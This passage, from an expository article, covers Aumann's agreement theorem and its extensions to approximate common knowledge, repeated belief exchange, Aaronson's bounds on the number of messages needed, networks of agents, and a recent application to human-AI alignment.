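# Agreement and disagreement among AI agents that share their beliefs

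## Why agents who know each other's beliefs must agree

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory about agents that know one another's beliefs about the same question. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the first of them in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two agents that start from the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both agents know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the two probabilities are equal. Economists have since built on the theorem, mostly to explain when traders with private information will refuse to bet against each other.

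The theorem covers anything, human or not, that has a probability distribution and updates it on evidence by a fixed rule. It therefore applies to software agents that exchange forecasts, provided they meet its conditions. Whether trained systems such as language models meet those conditions is a largely empirical question.

Aumann illustrated his theorem with a coin. Two people consider every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and each makes one private toss. The one who sees heads now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The case is harder when each makes several tosses and neither knows how many the other made. Three heads in four tosses also lead to 2/3, and one head in four also leads to 1/3, so neither person can tell how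 many tosses the other's number is based on, and each may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses. Aumann granted that one round of revision need not make the numbers equal, but his theorem implies that they will eventually be equal if the two keep reporting their revised numbers.

### An example with nine states

One example can introduce the few terms the theorem needs. Liang (2022) uses the same example for teaching in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. The agents here are called A and B.

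A *state* is one way the world might be, specified in every detail relevant to the question. The example has nine states, numbered 1 to 9. An *event* is a set of states, and it happens if the true state is in the set. The example concerns the event E = {3, 4}. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives the states before it sees any evidence of its own. Both agents give every state a probability of 1/9, so they have a *common prior*, and both start with a probability of 2/9 for E.

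Each agent's evidence is represented by a *partition*, which divides the states into cells that do not overlap. The agent learns only which of its cells holds the true state. A's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. B's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1, so A learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3, while B learns that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Each agent then *conditionalizes*: it drops the states that its evidence rules out and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. The probability it now gives an event is its *posterior*. For an agent whose cell is C, the posterior for E is

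P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C).

A has three equally likely states left, one of them in E, so A's posterior is 1/3. B has four left, two of them in E, so B's posterior is 1/2. The table gives each agent's posterior in every state.

| True state | A's posterior for E | B's posterior for E | Does E happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | no |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | yes |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | yes |
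| 5 or 6 | 1/3 | 0 | no |
| 7 or 8 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | no |

Both agents are also *calibrated*, meaning that the event happens in 70% of the cases where an agent says 70%, and likewise for every other number. A says 1/3 in states 1 to 6, and E happens in two of them. B says 1/2 in states 1 to 4, and E happens in two of them. Whenever either agent says 0, E does not happen. So two calibrated agents can still give different probabilities in the same state.

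### Knowing a number and commonly knowing it

An agent *knows* an event when every state in its cell belongs to the event. By this definition, each agent in the example knows the other's posterior before they communicate. A's cell {1, 2, 3} lies inside B's cell {1, 2, 3, 4}, so A knows which cell B is in and that B's posterior is 1/2. B does not know whether A's cell is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, because B cannot rule out state 4. But A's posterior is 1/3 in both cells, so B knows A's posterior too.

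A and B know each other's posteriors, and the posteriors differ. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires the posteriors to be common knowledge. An event is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the example, A knows B's posterior, but B does not know that A knows it. B cannot rule out state 4, in which A would have learned only that the state is 4, 5 or 6. A would then not know B's posterior, which would be 1/2 in state 4 and 0 in state 5 or 6.

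Aumann gave a smaller case of the same kind, with four equally likely states. The first agent's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the second's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the event is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. The first agent's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each agent knows the other's. But the second agent thinks the state might be 3, and in that state the first agent could not tell whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

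Nobody can check an endless list of conditions one by one, so the theory replaces the list with a single set. Liang pictures the two partitions written one above the other, with an ant on the true state. The ant can walk to any state in the same cell, and it can hop between the partitions while staying on the same state. The states it can reach form the smallest set that is common knowledge at the true state, and any other event is common knowledge there exactly when it contains this set. This works because each move corresponds to one link in the chain of "knows that". The states A considers possible are those in A's cell. The states A thinks B might consider possible are those in all the B cells that overlap A's cell, and each further "knows that" adds the cells that overlap the set so far.

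From state 1, A's cell leads to states 2 and 3, and B's cell leads to 4. From 4, A's cell {4, 5, 6} leads to 5 and 6. B's cell {5, 6, 7, 8} then leads to 7 and 8, and A's last cell leads to 9. Since all nine states can be reached, the only thing that is common knowledge at state 1 is that the state is one of the nine. In particular, neither "A's posterior is 1/3" nor "B's posterior is 1/2" is common knowledge, because the first is false in states 7 to 9 and the second is false in states 5 to 9.

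The idea of common knowledge is older than Aumann's agreement theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 report, and David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account in his 1969 book on convention. Aumann independently defined common knowledge in terms of partitions, which makes the theorem's proof only a few lines long.

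### The theorem and its proof

**Theorem (Aumann).** Suppose two agents, A and B, have a common prior, and at the true state it is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is a and B's is b. Then a = b.

The proof rests on a fact about averages, which Bonanno and Nehring (1997) state as a lemma in their literature survey, *Agreeing to Disagree*. Suppose that a set F divides into non-overlapping pieces F₁, …, Fₘ, and that the probability of E given each piece is the same number q. Then the probability of E given F is also q. For each piece, P(E and Fⱼ) = q · P(Fⱼ), by the definition of conditional probability. Adding these equations over all the pieces gives P(E and F) = q · P(F), and dividing by P(F) gives P(E | F) = q.

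Now let M be the smallest set that is common knowledge at the true state, the set of all states the ant can reach. M is made up of whole cells of A's partition, because an ant that reaches one state in a cell can reach the rest of that cell. It is common knowledge that A's posterior is a, so A's posterior is a at every state of M, and therefore in every one of the A cells that make up M. By the lemma,

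P(E | M) = a.

M is equally made up of whole cells of B's partition, and B's posterior is b in every one of them. By the lemma again,

P(E | M) = b.

Both agents have the same prior, so P(E | M) is the same in both equations, and a = b. The argument works for any finite number of agents, since every agent's posterior equals P(E | M).

Aumann published this result "with some diffidence", because he thought it mathematically trivial once the framework was in place. Each agent's posterior is an average over its own cell, and the cells differ. But when the posteriors are common knowledge, each is constant over a region that can be divided exactly into either agent's cells, so both posteriors equal the average over that region.

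Two agents can have the same posterior even when their evidence differs. Suppose the nine states and A's cells stay the same, but B's cells are {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} and {3, 6, 9}, and the event is {1, 5, 9}. Every cell of either agent then contains exactly one state of the event, so both posteriors are 1/3 whatever the true state is, and this is common knowledge. Yet neither agent knows which cell the other is in.

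Bonanno and Nehring point out that the theorem also allows two agents to have common knowledge that their opinions differ, as long as the opinions themselves are not common knowledge. Suppose a fair coin has landed and only B has looked. A's posterior for heads is 1/2, and B's is 0 or 1. Both agents know this, know that both know it, and so on, so it is common knowledge that they disagree. But B's posterior is not common knowledge, because A does not know whether it is 0 or 1.

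The agents cannot have common knowledge of the direction of their disagreement. If it were common knowledge that A's posterior was at least 0.6 and B's was below 0.6, then P(E | M) would be at least 0.6 by averaging over A's cells and below 0.6 by averaging over B's, which is impossible. The same argument applies to expected amounts of money, which is why the result matters for trade. Two agents that care only about expected gain can never have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet with each other, because whatever one wins, the other loses.

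### What the proof uses

The proof assumes that the agents have a common prior, that they update by conditionalizing, that their evidence is true (the cell an agent learns always contains the true state), and that all of this, together with their two posteriors, is common knowledge between them. This section explains where the proof uses each assumption and how strong that assumption is. Later sections cover agents with different priors and agents that doubt each other's reasoning.

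The proof uses the common prior only at the end, to combine the two equations for P(E | M). Aumann traced the case for a common prior to John Harsanyi, who argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs, and that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities, and this should be rare if they have common priors and trust each other. He did not think the evidence was conclusive, since even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic errors like those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented in 1974.

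Common knowledge of the partitions means that each agent knows what the other would have learned in every possible state. Aumann remarked that this seemingly strong assumption adds no restriction, because the full description of a state includes how each agent gets its information. Liang shows how this works with two states, 1 and 2. A always learns which of them is true. B may learn it too, or may learn nothing, and A does not know which. Splitting each state according to whether B is informed gives four states. A's cells now group the informed and uninformed versions of each original state, so A's uncertainty about B's evidence becomes ordinary uncertainty about the state. However, the common prior must now cover the enlarged set of states, so the agents must start with the same probabilities about each other's sources of information as well as about the world, which is a lot to assume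 of two people with long separate histories.

The assumption that agents never take something false to be known is harder to drop than the rest of the partition structure. In a partition, an agent that does not know something always knows that it does not know it. According to Bonanno and Nehring, Dov Samet showed in 1990 that the agreement theorem holds without this property, as long as agents never take something false to be known and they know what they know. John Geanakoplos further weakened the requirement that agents know what they know, but he also kept the requirement that what they take to be known is true.

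Conditionalizing matters because it produces the averaging lemma, which suggests a version of the theorem without probabilities. Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 considered agents that choose actions by a shared rule. The rule must satisfy the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if an agent would take the same action whichever of several mutually exclusive cases it learned to be true, it also takes that action when it knows only that one of them is true. If two agents share such a rule and have common knowledge of what each plans to do, they must plan to do the same thing. In Bacharach's story, two detectives from the same police school work on one murder with different clues. On the last night, they tell each other whom they will arrest but reveal nothing about their clues. If the two plans have become common knowledge by the time they part, both detectives will arrest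 the same person.

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the principle is stronger in its technical form than the story suggests. Suppose there are three suspects, A, B and C. The school's rule is to indict the culprit if known, arrest the alphabetically first of the remaining two if exactly one suspect is cleared, and otherwise arrest nobody. One detective has cleared C and plans to arrest A. The other has no clues and plans no arrest. Hearing the colleague's plan does not change this, because a detective who had cleared B would also plan to arrest A. The two keep disagreeing, although the rule seems sensible. The rule violates the principle only when the description of a state includes the clues. "C is cleared" and "B is cleared" both lead to the arrest of A, but knowing only that one of them is true clears nobody and so leads to no arrest. Conditional probabilities never behave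 this way, since the lemma holds for every set and every way of dividing it. An agent that reports probabilities and conditionalizes therefore always satisfies the principle, but an agent that follows some other rule may not.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

Strict common knowledge is hard to achieve over any channel that can fail. Ariel Rubinstein's email game of 1989, which Liang works through, is a well-known demonstration. Two players each choose a safe action or a risky one, and the risky one succeeds only if both choose it and conditions are favourable. Only the first player learns the conditions. If they are favourable, the first player's computer emails the second player's, which automatically confirms receipt, and the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small chance of being lost, so the exchange stops after a finite number of messages.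 In the only equilibrium in which the first player plays safe under unfavourable conditions, both players play safe however many messages arrive. A player whose computer has sent its last email thinks that email was more likely than not lost, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier message, back to the case where no email was sent and the first player plays safe. A hundred levels of "I know that you know" therefore may not have anything like the effect of common knowledge.

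In 1989, Dov Monderer and Samet proposed a different approximation to common knowledge. They kept every level of the chain, rather than stopping at some depth, but replaced knowledge with high-probability belief at each level. An agent *p-believes* an event if it gives the event a probability of at least p. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. As with common knowledge, a single set can replace this endless list of conditions. The event is common p-belief if some set Z contains the true state and, at every state in Z, each agent p-believes both Z and the event.

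Monderer and Samet proved an approximate agreement theorem for common p-belief, and Zvika Neeman refined it in 1996. In the refined version, if agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p (Pacuit and Yang, *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, 2025). When p = 1, the posteriors are equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

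The nine-state example illustrates this version. Take Z = {1, 2, 3}. In those states A is certain of Z, and B, who also considers state 4 possible, gives Z a probability of 3/4. Both agents are certain of the two posteriors there. So at state 1 the posteriors are common 3/4-belief, and by the theorem they can differ by at most 1/4. They differ by 1/6. p can't be higher than 3/4, because a set to which B gave more than 3/4 would have to include state 4, where A gives only 1/3 to B's having the posterior 1/2. The 1/4 probability that B gives to state 4 keeps the agents' knowledge from being common, and it also limits how far apart their posteriors can be.

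The proof follows Aumann's with one change. Let C be the set of states at which the posteriors are common p-belief. Let S be the union of all A cells in which A gives C a probability of at least p, and let T be the corresponding union of B cells. A's posterior is constant on S, so by the lemma it equals P(E | S), and B's posterior equals P(E | T) for the same reason. With common knowledge S and T would be the same set. Here they may differ, but C lies inside both and makes up at least a share p of each. The part of C outside E keeps P(E | S) down, and the part of C inside E holds P(E | T) up:

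P(E | S) ≤ 1 − P(C outside E) / P(S), and P(E | T) ≥ P(C inside E) / P(T).

Subtracting the second from the first, and replacing both P(S) and P(T) with the larger of the two, M, shows that the difference is at most 1 − P(C)/M, which is at most 1 − p. Swapping S and T gives the same bound in the other direction.

The limit cannot be lowered in general. Suppose there are eleven equally likely states. A would recognise state 11 but cannot tell the other ten apart, and B would recognise state 10 but cannot tell the other ten apart. The event is {10} and the true state is 1, so A's posterior is 1/10 and B's is 0. Each agent gives the set {1, …, 9} a probability of 9/10, so the posteriors are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.1.

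Pacuit and Yang asked how much of probability theory such a result needs. They replaced probabilities with *plausibility measures*, which assign each event a value from an ordered scale with a top and a bottom. The values need not be numbers, and some pairs of values may not be comparable. Probabilities are a special case, as are several rival formalisms for uncertain belief, such as ranking functions and Dempster–Shafer belief functions. The theorem fails for plausibility measures in general, and Pacuit and Yang identify two conditions it needs. First, there must be a way to add values, because otherwise "differ by at most" has no meaning. Second, a counterpart of the averaging lemma must hold: if the plausibility of an event given each of several separate cases lies between two values, then its plausibility given that one of the cases is true also lies between them.

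Pacuit and Yang require one more assumption, which can take either of two forms. The first is that the scale has a multiplication that works as it does for conditional probabilities, so that whenever X lies inside Y and Y inside Z, the plausibility of X given Z is the product of X given Y and Y given Z. The second is that the measure satisfies two conditions on comparisons, which do not require multiplication. Neither form implies the other. The theorems cover, among others, agents with *lexicographic* beliefs, who hold a first theory and fall back on a second when the evidence contradicts the first. Pacuit and Yang report that the theorem typically fails or becomes trivial for models of belief that violate the conditions. An agreement theorem can therefore apply to an agent whose confidence does not behave exactly like a probability, but only if that confidence averages properly over cases.

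*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) introduces a notion of nearly common knowledge with two parameters, δ and ε, and bounds how far apart two agents' posteriors can be in terms of δ and ε. The bound also applies to estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, and the paper covers agents that send their posteriors back and forth.

### The proof in Lean

In 2026 the economist Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group at the start-up Axiom Math formalised Aumann's theorem in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. The project's public repository, *Agree to Disagree*, contains the output of Axiom Math's AI system, AxiomProver, for both Aumann's theorem and a version for p-belief. People then tidied the output for Aumann's theorem by hand for the accompanying paper, whose subtitle includes the phrase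 "assumption accounting".

Aumann's paper contains a proof, the one given above, that is complete for the framework he set out. Press coverage overstated what Axiom added. *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem until Axiom did. The Lean proof adds a guarantee that every assumption is explicit. Kominers told Lichtenberg that "the proof was implicitly relying on more than people realized", without naming the assumption he had in mind.

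Kominers's result was announced at an anniversary workshop, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about in his blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. Aaronson was unsure what there was to learn from the result. In the comments, he wrote that everyone had understood for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior. A reader, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the formalisation shows that the theorem needs less than that. The two agents only have to agree on one number, the prior probability of E given the set M.

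The proof above confirms Martin's point. If the agents have separate priors, P₁ for A and P₂ for B, the lemma still gives P₁(E | M) = a and P₂(E | M) = b. The proof uses the common prior only to make P₁(E | M) and P₂(E | M) equal. The agents may disagree to any extent about states outside M, about how likely M was, and about how probability is spread over the states within M, as long as they assign E the same probability given M.

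Once the posteriors are common knowledge, the weaker condition P₁(E | M) = P₂(E | M) holds exactly when a = b, so assuming it amounts to assuming that the agents agree. A common prior is a stronger assumption, but one can make it before knowing which event will come up or what M will be, and it then guarantees agreement in every case. For agents without a common prior, the weaker condition specifies what must match, one probability for each question they discuss, but gives no reason to expect a match.

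## What repeated exchange of beliefs does, and how long it takes

Aumann's theorem concerns posteriors that are already common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two agents can make their posteriors common knowledge by talking. The agents take turns making *belief reports*, in which the speaker states its current posterior for the event and nothing else. If the agents have a common prior and each agent's information partition has finitely many cells, they reach the same posterior after finitely many reports.

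### The procedure on nine states

A report carries information because each agent knows the other's partition. The listener can work out what the speaker would have reported in every state and rule out the states in which the report would have been different. Both agents can do this calculation and know that the other can, so the states are ruled out publicly. At any moment, R is the set of states not yet ruled out, and each agent knows that the true state is in the part of its own cell that lies inside R.

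In the nine-state example, A's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and B's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4}, the true state is 1, and A speaks first.

| Report | What the speaker would have reported elsewhere | States left open |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 0 in states 7, 8 and 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 0 in states 5 and 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 1 in state 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
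| B: 1/3 | the same in every open state | 1, 2, 3 |

A reports 1/3 twice, and only the second report changes B's belief. B learns nothing about the state from the first, because B had already excluded 7, 8 and 9. A learns nothing from B's report of 1/2, because A had already excluded 5 and 6, but B does not know this. If the state were 4, A's cell would have been {4, 5, 6}, and A would have used B's report to rule out 5 and 6. A would then have been certain of the event and reported 1. When A reports 1/3 again, B learns that its report did not change A's belief, so B rules out state 4 and moves from 1/2 to 1/3.

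The procedure has to end in agreement. If both agents report in turn and neither report rules out any state, then A's report would have been the same in every open state, and so would B's. Their posteriors are therefore common knowledge, so Aumann's proof applies to R and both posteriors equal P(E | R).

The number of cells limits how long this takes. A's report depends only on A's cell, so if it rules out any state, it rules out all the remaining states in at least one of A's cells. The same holds for B. If each agent reports once per round, every round before the last removes at least one cell, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the total number of cells the two agents have. In the example, the limit is six rounds, and the agents needed two. A later section discusses whether the belief they settle on is a good one.

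### Long stalemates

Two agents can make progress toward agreement even while the beliefs they exchange stay the same. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two agents can repeat the same two conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at the next.

The same nine states and cells give a small case of this kind if the event is {1, 5, 9} instead of {3, 4} and the true state is again 1. A's posterior is 1/3 in every cell, so A's first report rules out nothing. B reports 1/4, which rules out state 9, where B would have been certain. A's last cell now contains only 7 and 8, where A would report 0, so A's next report of 1/3 rules out both. B's second cell is now {5, 6}, where B would report 1/2, so B's next report of 1/4 rules out those states too. A's third report of 1/3 rules out state 4. B is left with {1, 2, 3} and reports 1/3. The full transcript is 1/3, 1/4,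 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/3.

The example can be extended to last any number of rounds. Take n² states, let A's cells be runs of n consecutive states and B's be runs of n + 1, with the last state in a B cell of its own, and let the event contain the first state of each B cell. A then announces a probability of 1/n and B announces 1/(n + 1) in each of n − 1 rounds. With n = 100, the agents disagree for 99 rounds. Each round removes states from the far end of the list until the removals reach B's own cell.

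### What a transcript can reveal

Bayesian agents can repeat themselves for 99 rounds. More generally, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that, with one exception, no finite transcript can show that two agents are not Bayesians with a common prior. Apart from that exception, for any finite list of alternating posteriors, some set of states, common prior and pair of partitions produces exactly that list and ends in agreement on its last number. The exception is that if one agent reports 0 or 1, the other must repeat it at once, because an agent whose evidence is always true can be certain only of what is true. A report of 99.9999% does not constrain the reply in this way.

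The proof works backwards from the end of the transcript. For example, two speakers who update correctly can produce the transcript 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, though it might look like one speaker giving way to a more forceful one. Suppose there are three states with prior probabilities 1/4, 1/12 and 2/3, and the event happens only in the first. The first speaker cannot tell the states apart and reports 1/4. The second speaker can recognise the third state but cannot tell the other two apart. The true state is the first, so the second speaker rules out the third and reports (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. The second speaker would have reported 0 in the third state, so the first speaker now rules that state out too and reports 3/4.

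The construction puts another report at the front of the list by adding more states that only the listener can recognise, with weights chosen so that the new opening speaker would make the required report whatever its cell. The opening report therefore reveals nothing, and the reply rules out the added states. Repeating this step produces a transcript of any length. The construction also covers conversations in which an expert never changes its opinion while the other party's opinion changes in any pattern short of certainty.

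An observer therefore cannot show from the numbers alone that a conversation was irrational, however strange it looks. Knowing the prior and the partitions as well would make this possible, because they determine what each agent should have reported at every turn. The theorem shows that a suitable prior exists for each transcript taken alone, but not how probable the transcript is under that prior. An argument about how fast agents approach agreement puts a limit on that probability.

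### How many messages approximate agreement takes

The limit based on cell counts is of little use when agents know a lot, because an agent with n bits of private information may have 2ⁿ cells. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), found that agents can still reach agreement without an impractically long conversation. He had initially conjectured that honest and rational people can go on disagreeing because the conversation they would need is too long.

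Aaronson required only *ε-agreement*, meaning that the agents' current estimates differ by at most ε, and only with probability at least 1 − δ under the common prior. Two agents then need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For example, they need at most 1,000 messages to bring their estimates within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 90%.

The reason is that disagreement between successive reports uses up a limited supply of error. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let a be the latest report, and let b be the next one, from an agent that has taken a into account. By ordinary algebra,

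(X − a)² = (X − b)² + (b − a)² + 2(X − b)(b − a).

The agent reporting b knows both a and b. Given everything that agent knows, the average of X is b, so X − b averages zero, and so does the last term. Taking averages over all states gives

expected (X − a)² = expected (X − b)² + expected (b − a)².

So the expected squared error falls from one report to the next by exactly the expected squared gap between them. As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each report lowers the error by more than δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so this can happen fewer than 1/(δε²) times. Aaronson's proof instead uses the expected square of the reports, which rises by as much as the error falls. The constant can be improved, because the expected squared error of a Bayesian agent's first report is at most 1/4. The argument also works for any quantity X between 0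 and 1.

In the first nine-state dialogue, the squared errors of the four reports, averaged over the nine possible true states, are 4/27, 3/27, 2/27 and 2/27. The error falls from each report to the next by the expected squared gap between them, which is 1/27, then 1/27, then 0.

Aaronson gives a second explanation of the result. A Bayesian agent's expectation of its future estimate is its current estimate, since an agent that expected its estimate to rise should have raised it already. The estimates therefore behave like a random walk without drift. While the agents disagree, each step is about ε in size, and a walk confined between 0 and 1 can last only about 1/ε² such steps.

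Suppose B gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a probability of 5%, and A replies with 90%. Because of this absence of drift, A should expect B's next estimate to be 90% on average, even though B has just said 5%. The estimate may turn out to be 85% or 95%, depending on what else B knows, but A has no reason to expect it to be near the midpoint of their two figures. Aaronson remarks that people, by contrast, seldom enter an argument expecting to convince or to be convinced.

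The squared-error argument also limits how often the strange transcripts of the previous section can occur. Suppose two agents make 100 reports that alternate between 1/4 and 3/4. Consecutive reports differ by 1/2, so the 99 squared gaps add up to 99/4. If such a conversation has probability p under the common prior, it contributes 99p/4 to the total fall in expected squared error. That total cannot exceed 1/4, so p is at most 1/99. Bayesians with a common prior could still produce one such transcript, but if a tenth of a large collection of conversations looked like this, the agents could not be Bayesians with a common prior that matches how often the cases arise.

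That last condition also matters for the bound, because 1 − δ is the probability the agents themselves would calculate. If their prior gave the true state almost no chance, the theorem doesn't limit the length of the conversation. Aaronson conjectured that in some problems, agents that had to agree within ε in every state would need to exchange a number of bits proportional to n. His definition also requires agreement only at some step, and agents that nearly agree at one step may disagree sharply at the next. The assumption that agents are Bayesian matters less, since the same kind of bound can be derived from calibration alone, as a later section shows.

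### Shorter messages and fading messages

In the procedure so far, which Aaronson calls the *standard protocol*, each message is an exact posterior, which can have infinitely many digits. Even a short conversation might therefore involve a great deal of communication. Aaronson ruled this out with a version in which each message takes two bits. It uses an imaginary observer who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private evidence, so both agents can calculate the observer's estimate. The speaker says "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above the observer's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant.

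Some communication is unavoidable under any protocol. For example, if each agent holds a random whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ and they want to agree on the sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each must send a number of bits that grows with log(1/ε). This is far below 1/ε², and Aaronson left open whether any problem requires close to 1/ε² bits under every protocol.

For the standard protocol he did find such a problem. A holds a list of random signs x₁, x₂, …, each +1 or −1, and B holds a similar list y₁, y₂, …. The quantity they estimate is

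1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. At first A can evaluate only the term x₁, and B can evaluate nothing. A's report reveals x₁, which settles that term but lets B evaluate x₁y₁, so B's estimate now differs from A's by 2ε. B's report reveals y₁, which lets A evaluate y₁x₂, and so on. Each report removes one disagreement and creates another of the same size, until almost 1/ε² messages have passed.

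Aaronson proposed an *attenuated protocol* for such cases, in which messages gradually become less informative. Each agent sends k signs in a single message. The i-th is the agent's true sign with probability 1 − i/k, and otherwise a coin toss. This is meant to leave many small disagreements, which tend to cancel, instead of the full-sized last disagreement that remains when a conversation stops abruptly. By Aaronson's calculation, two messages are then enough, with a length that depends on δ but not on ε. But the calculation writes each agent's final estimate in terms of the other's true signs, although the agent has received only noisy copies of them. Where a copy is wrong, the two estimates differ by more than the formula allows, so the advantage of fading messages needs a fuller argument than he gives.

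### Three or more agents

Adding agents changes little if every agent hears every report. Each report can still rule out states for everyone, and once a full round of reports rules out no more, all the agents' posteriors equal P(E | R), where R is the set of states that remain.

The harder case is *pairwise* communication, where each report reaches only one listener. In the setting Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki studied in 1990, each agent can send messages only to certain others, but a chain of messages can lead from any agent to any other. A protocol is *fair* if it uses every permitted link infinitely often. They proved that agents who have a common prior and report their posteriors under a fair protocol all reach the same posterior after finitely many messages.

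The squared-error argument explains why agents end up agreeing when messages travel in a circle. Suppose A reports to B, B to C and C to A, and the exchange has gone on until nobody learns anything new. B has taken A's report into account, so B's expected squared error is A's minus the expected squared gap between them. The same holds for C relative to B, and for A relative to C. A's expected squared error therefore equals itself minus the three expected squared gaps, so all three must be zero.

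Agents that exchange probabilities in pairs can reach consensus through any pattern of exchanges, but agents that exchange only decisions may need a more careful arrangement. Parikh and Krasucki also considered agents that report the value of some other function of what they know, such as a planned action. *Consensus, communication and knowledge*, by Ménager, summarises their results. Pairwise reports lead to consensus if the function is *convex*, as probability is, which means that its value for two separate cases taken together is a weighted average of its values for each. It may not be enough for the function to be *union-consistent*, which means that it satisfies the sure-thing principle that Bacharach's detectives needed. Krasucki showed in 1996 that union consistency is enough if the protocol contains no cycles.

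Agents can also arrive at the same numbers without those numbers becoming common knowledge. Tsakas and Voorneveld showed in *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* that, contrary to earlier claims, pairwise communication under a fair protocol may never make the agents' messages common knowledge. The messages do become common knowledge if each agent passes on, along with its own message, the latest message it knows of from every other agent.

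Aaronson extended his bound to this setting. Let N be the number of agents and d the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. The agents send reports outwards from one agent along a tree of links, then back inwards, and repeat. Any given pair of agents then agrees within ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of messages proportional to Nd²/(δε²). Replacing δ with δ/N² gives the number needed for all pairs to agree at once with that probability. The number of messages depends on the size and shape of the network, but still not on how much the agents know.

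### Agents with limited computation

Even a short conversation may be impractical if each message takes too long to compute. If each of two agents has n bits of private information, the prior covers up to 2²ⁿ states, and computing an exact posterior may require summing over an enormous number of them. Robin Hanson called agents *Bayesian wannabes* if they understand what a Bayesian would do but lack the computing power to do it.

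Two such agents could agree trivially by ignoring their evidence and both reporting 1/2, so Aaronson needed a standard for an honest attempt. He required that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the true state and the whole transcript, have almost no chance of telling the agents from real Bayesians. He assumed that the agents can evaluate the quantity of interest in any given state, and that for any state they can draw random samples from the states either agent would consider possible there.

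The standard cannot be met if reports are exact, because when the correct posterior lies almost on the border between two messages, an estimate from samples will often fall on the wrong side. Aaronson therefore had even the ideal Bayesians add a little random noise to every report, so that a small error in the estimate changes the probabilities of the possible messages only slightly. With this noise, the agents still agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages.

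The agents follow the nine-state procedure, but with sampling instead of exact elimination. To calculate its reports, A draws K states from those it considers possible. For each of these, it draws K states that B would consider possible there, then K that A would consider possible in each of those, and so on, with one level for every message in the conversation. B builds a similar tree. When a report arrives, the listener estimates what the speaker would have reported in each sampled state and gives more weight to states where the estimate is close to the actual report.

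The tree has about K^T branches, where T is the number of messages and K must be very large. The total number of uses of the two abilities does not depend on n, which was the point of the result, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even with ε and δ both at 1/2, it exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴, a number with about 11,000 digits. Aaronson accepted that this is useless in practice, but he expected better analysis to lower the exponent. He also pointed out that the procedure assumes agents cannot sample directly from the states that fit what they have already heard. Agents that could do so would avoid most of this computation.

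### Many agents, many tasks and no common prior

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Aran Nayebi applies this line of work to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The agents are people and AI systems, and they have to agree on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy.

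Nayebi considers N agents and M tasks. Each task j has its own finite set of states and its own quantity fⱼ between 0 and 1, which might measure how good an outcome is. Each agent has its own prior for each task. After their conversation, the agents are in *⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement* if, for every task and every pair of agents, their estimates of fⱼ differ by at most εⱼ with probability greater than 1 − δⱼ. As in Aumann's setting, the partitions are common knowledge, but Nayebi does not assume a common prior. A number ν measures how far apart two agents' priors are, and it is zero exactly when the priors are the same.

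Nayebi's upper bound for agents with unlimited computing power is a number of messages proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

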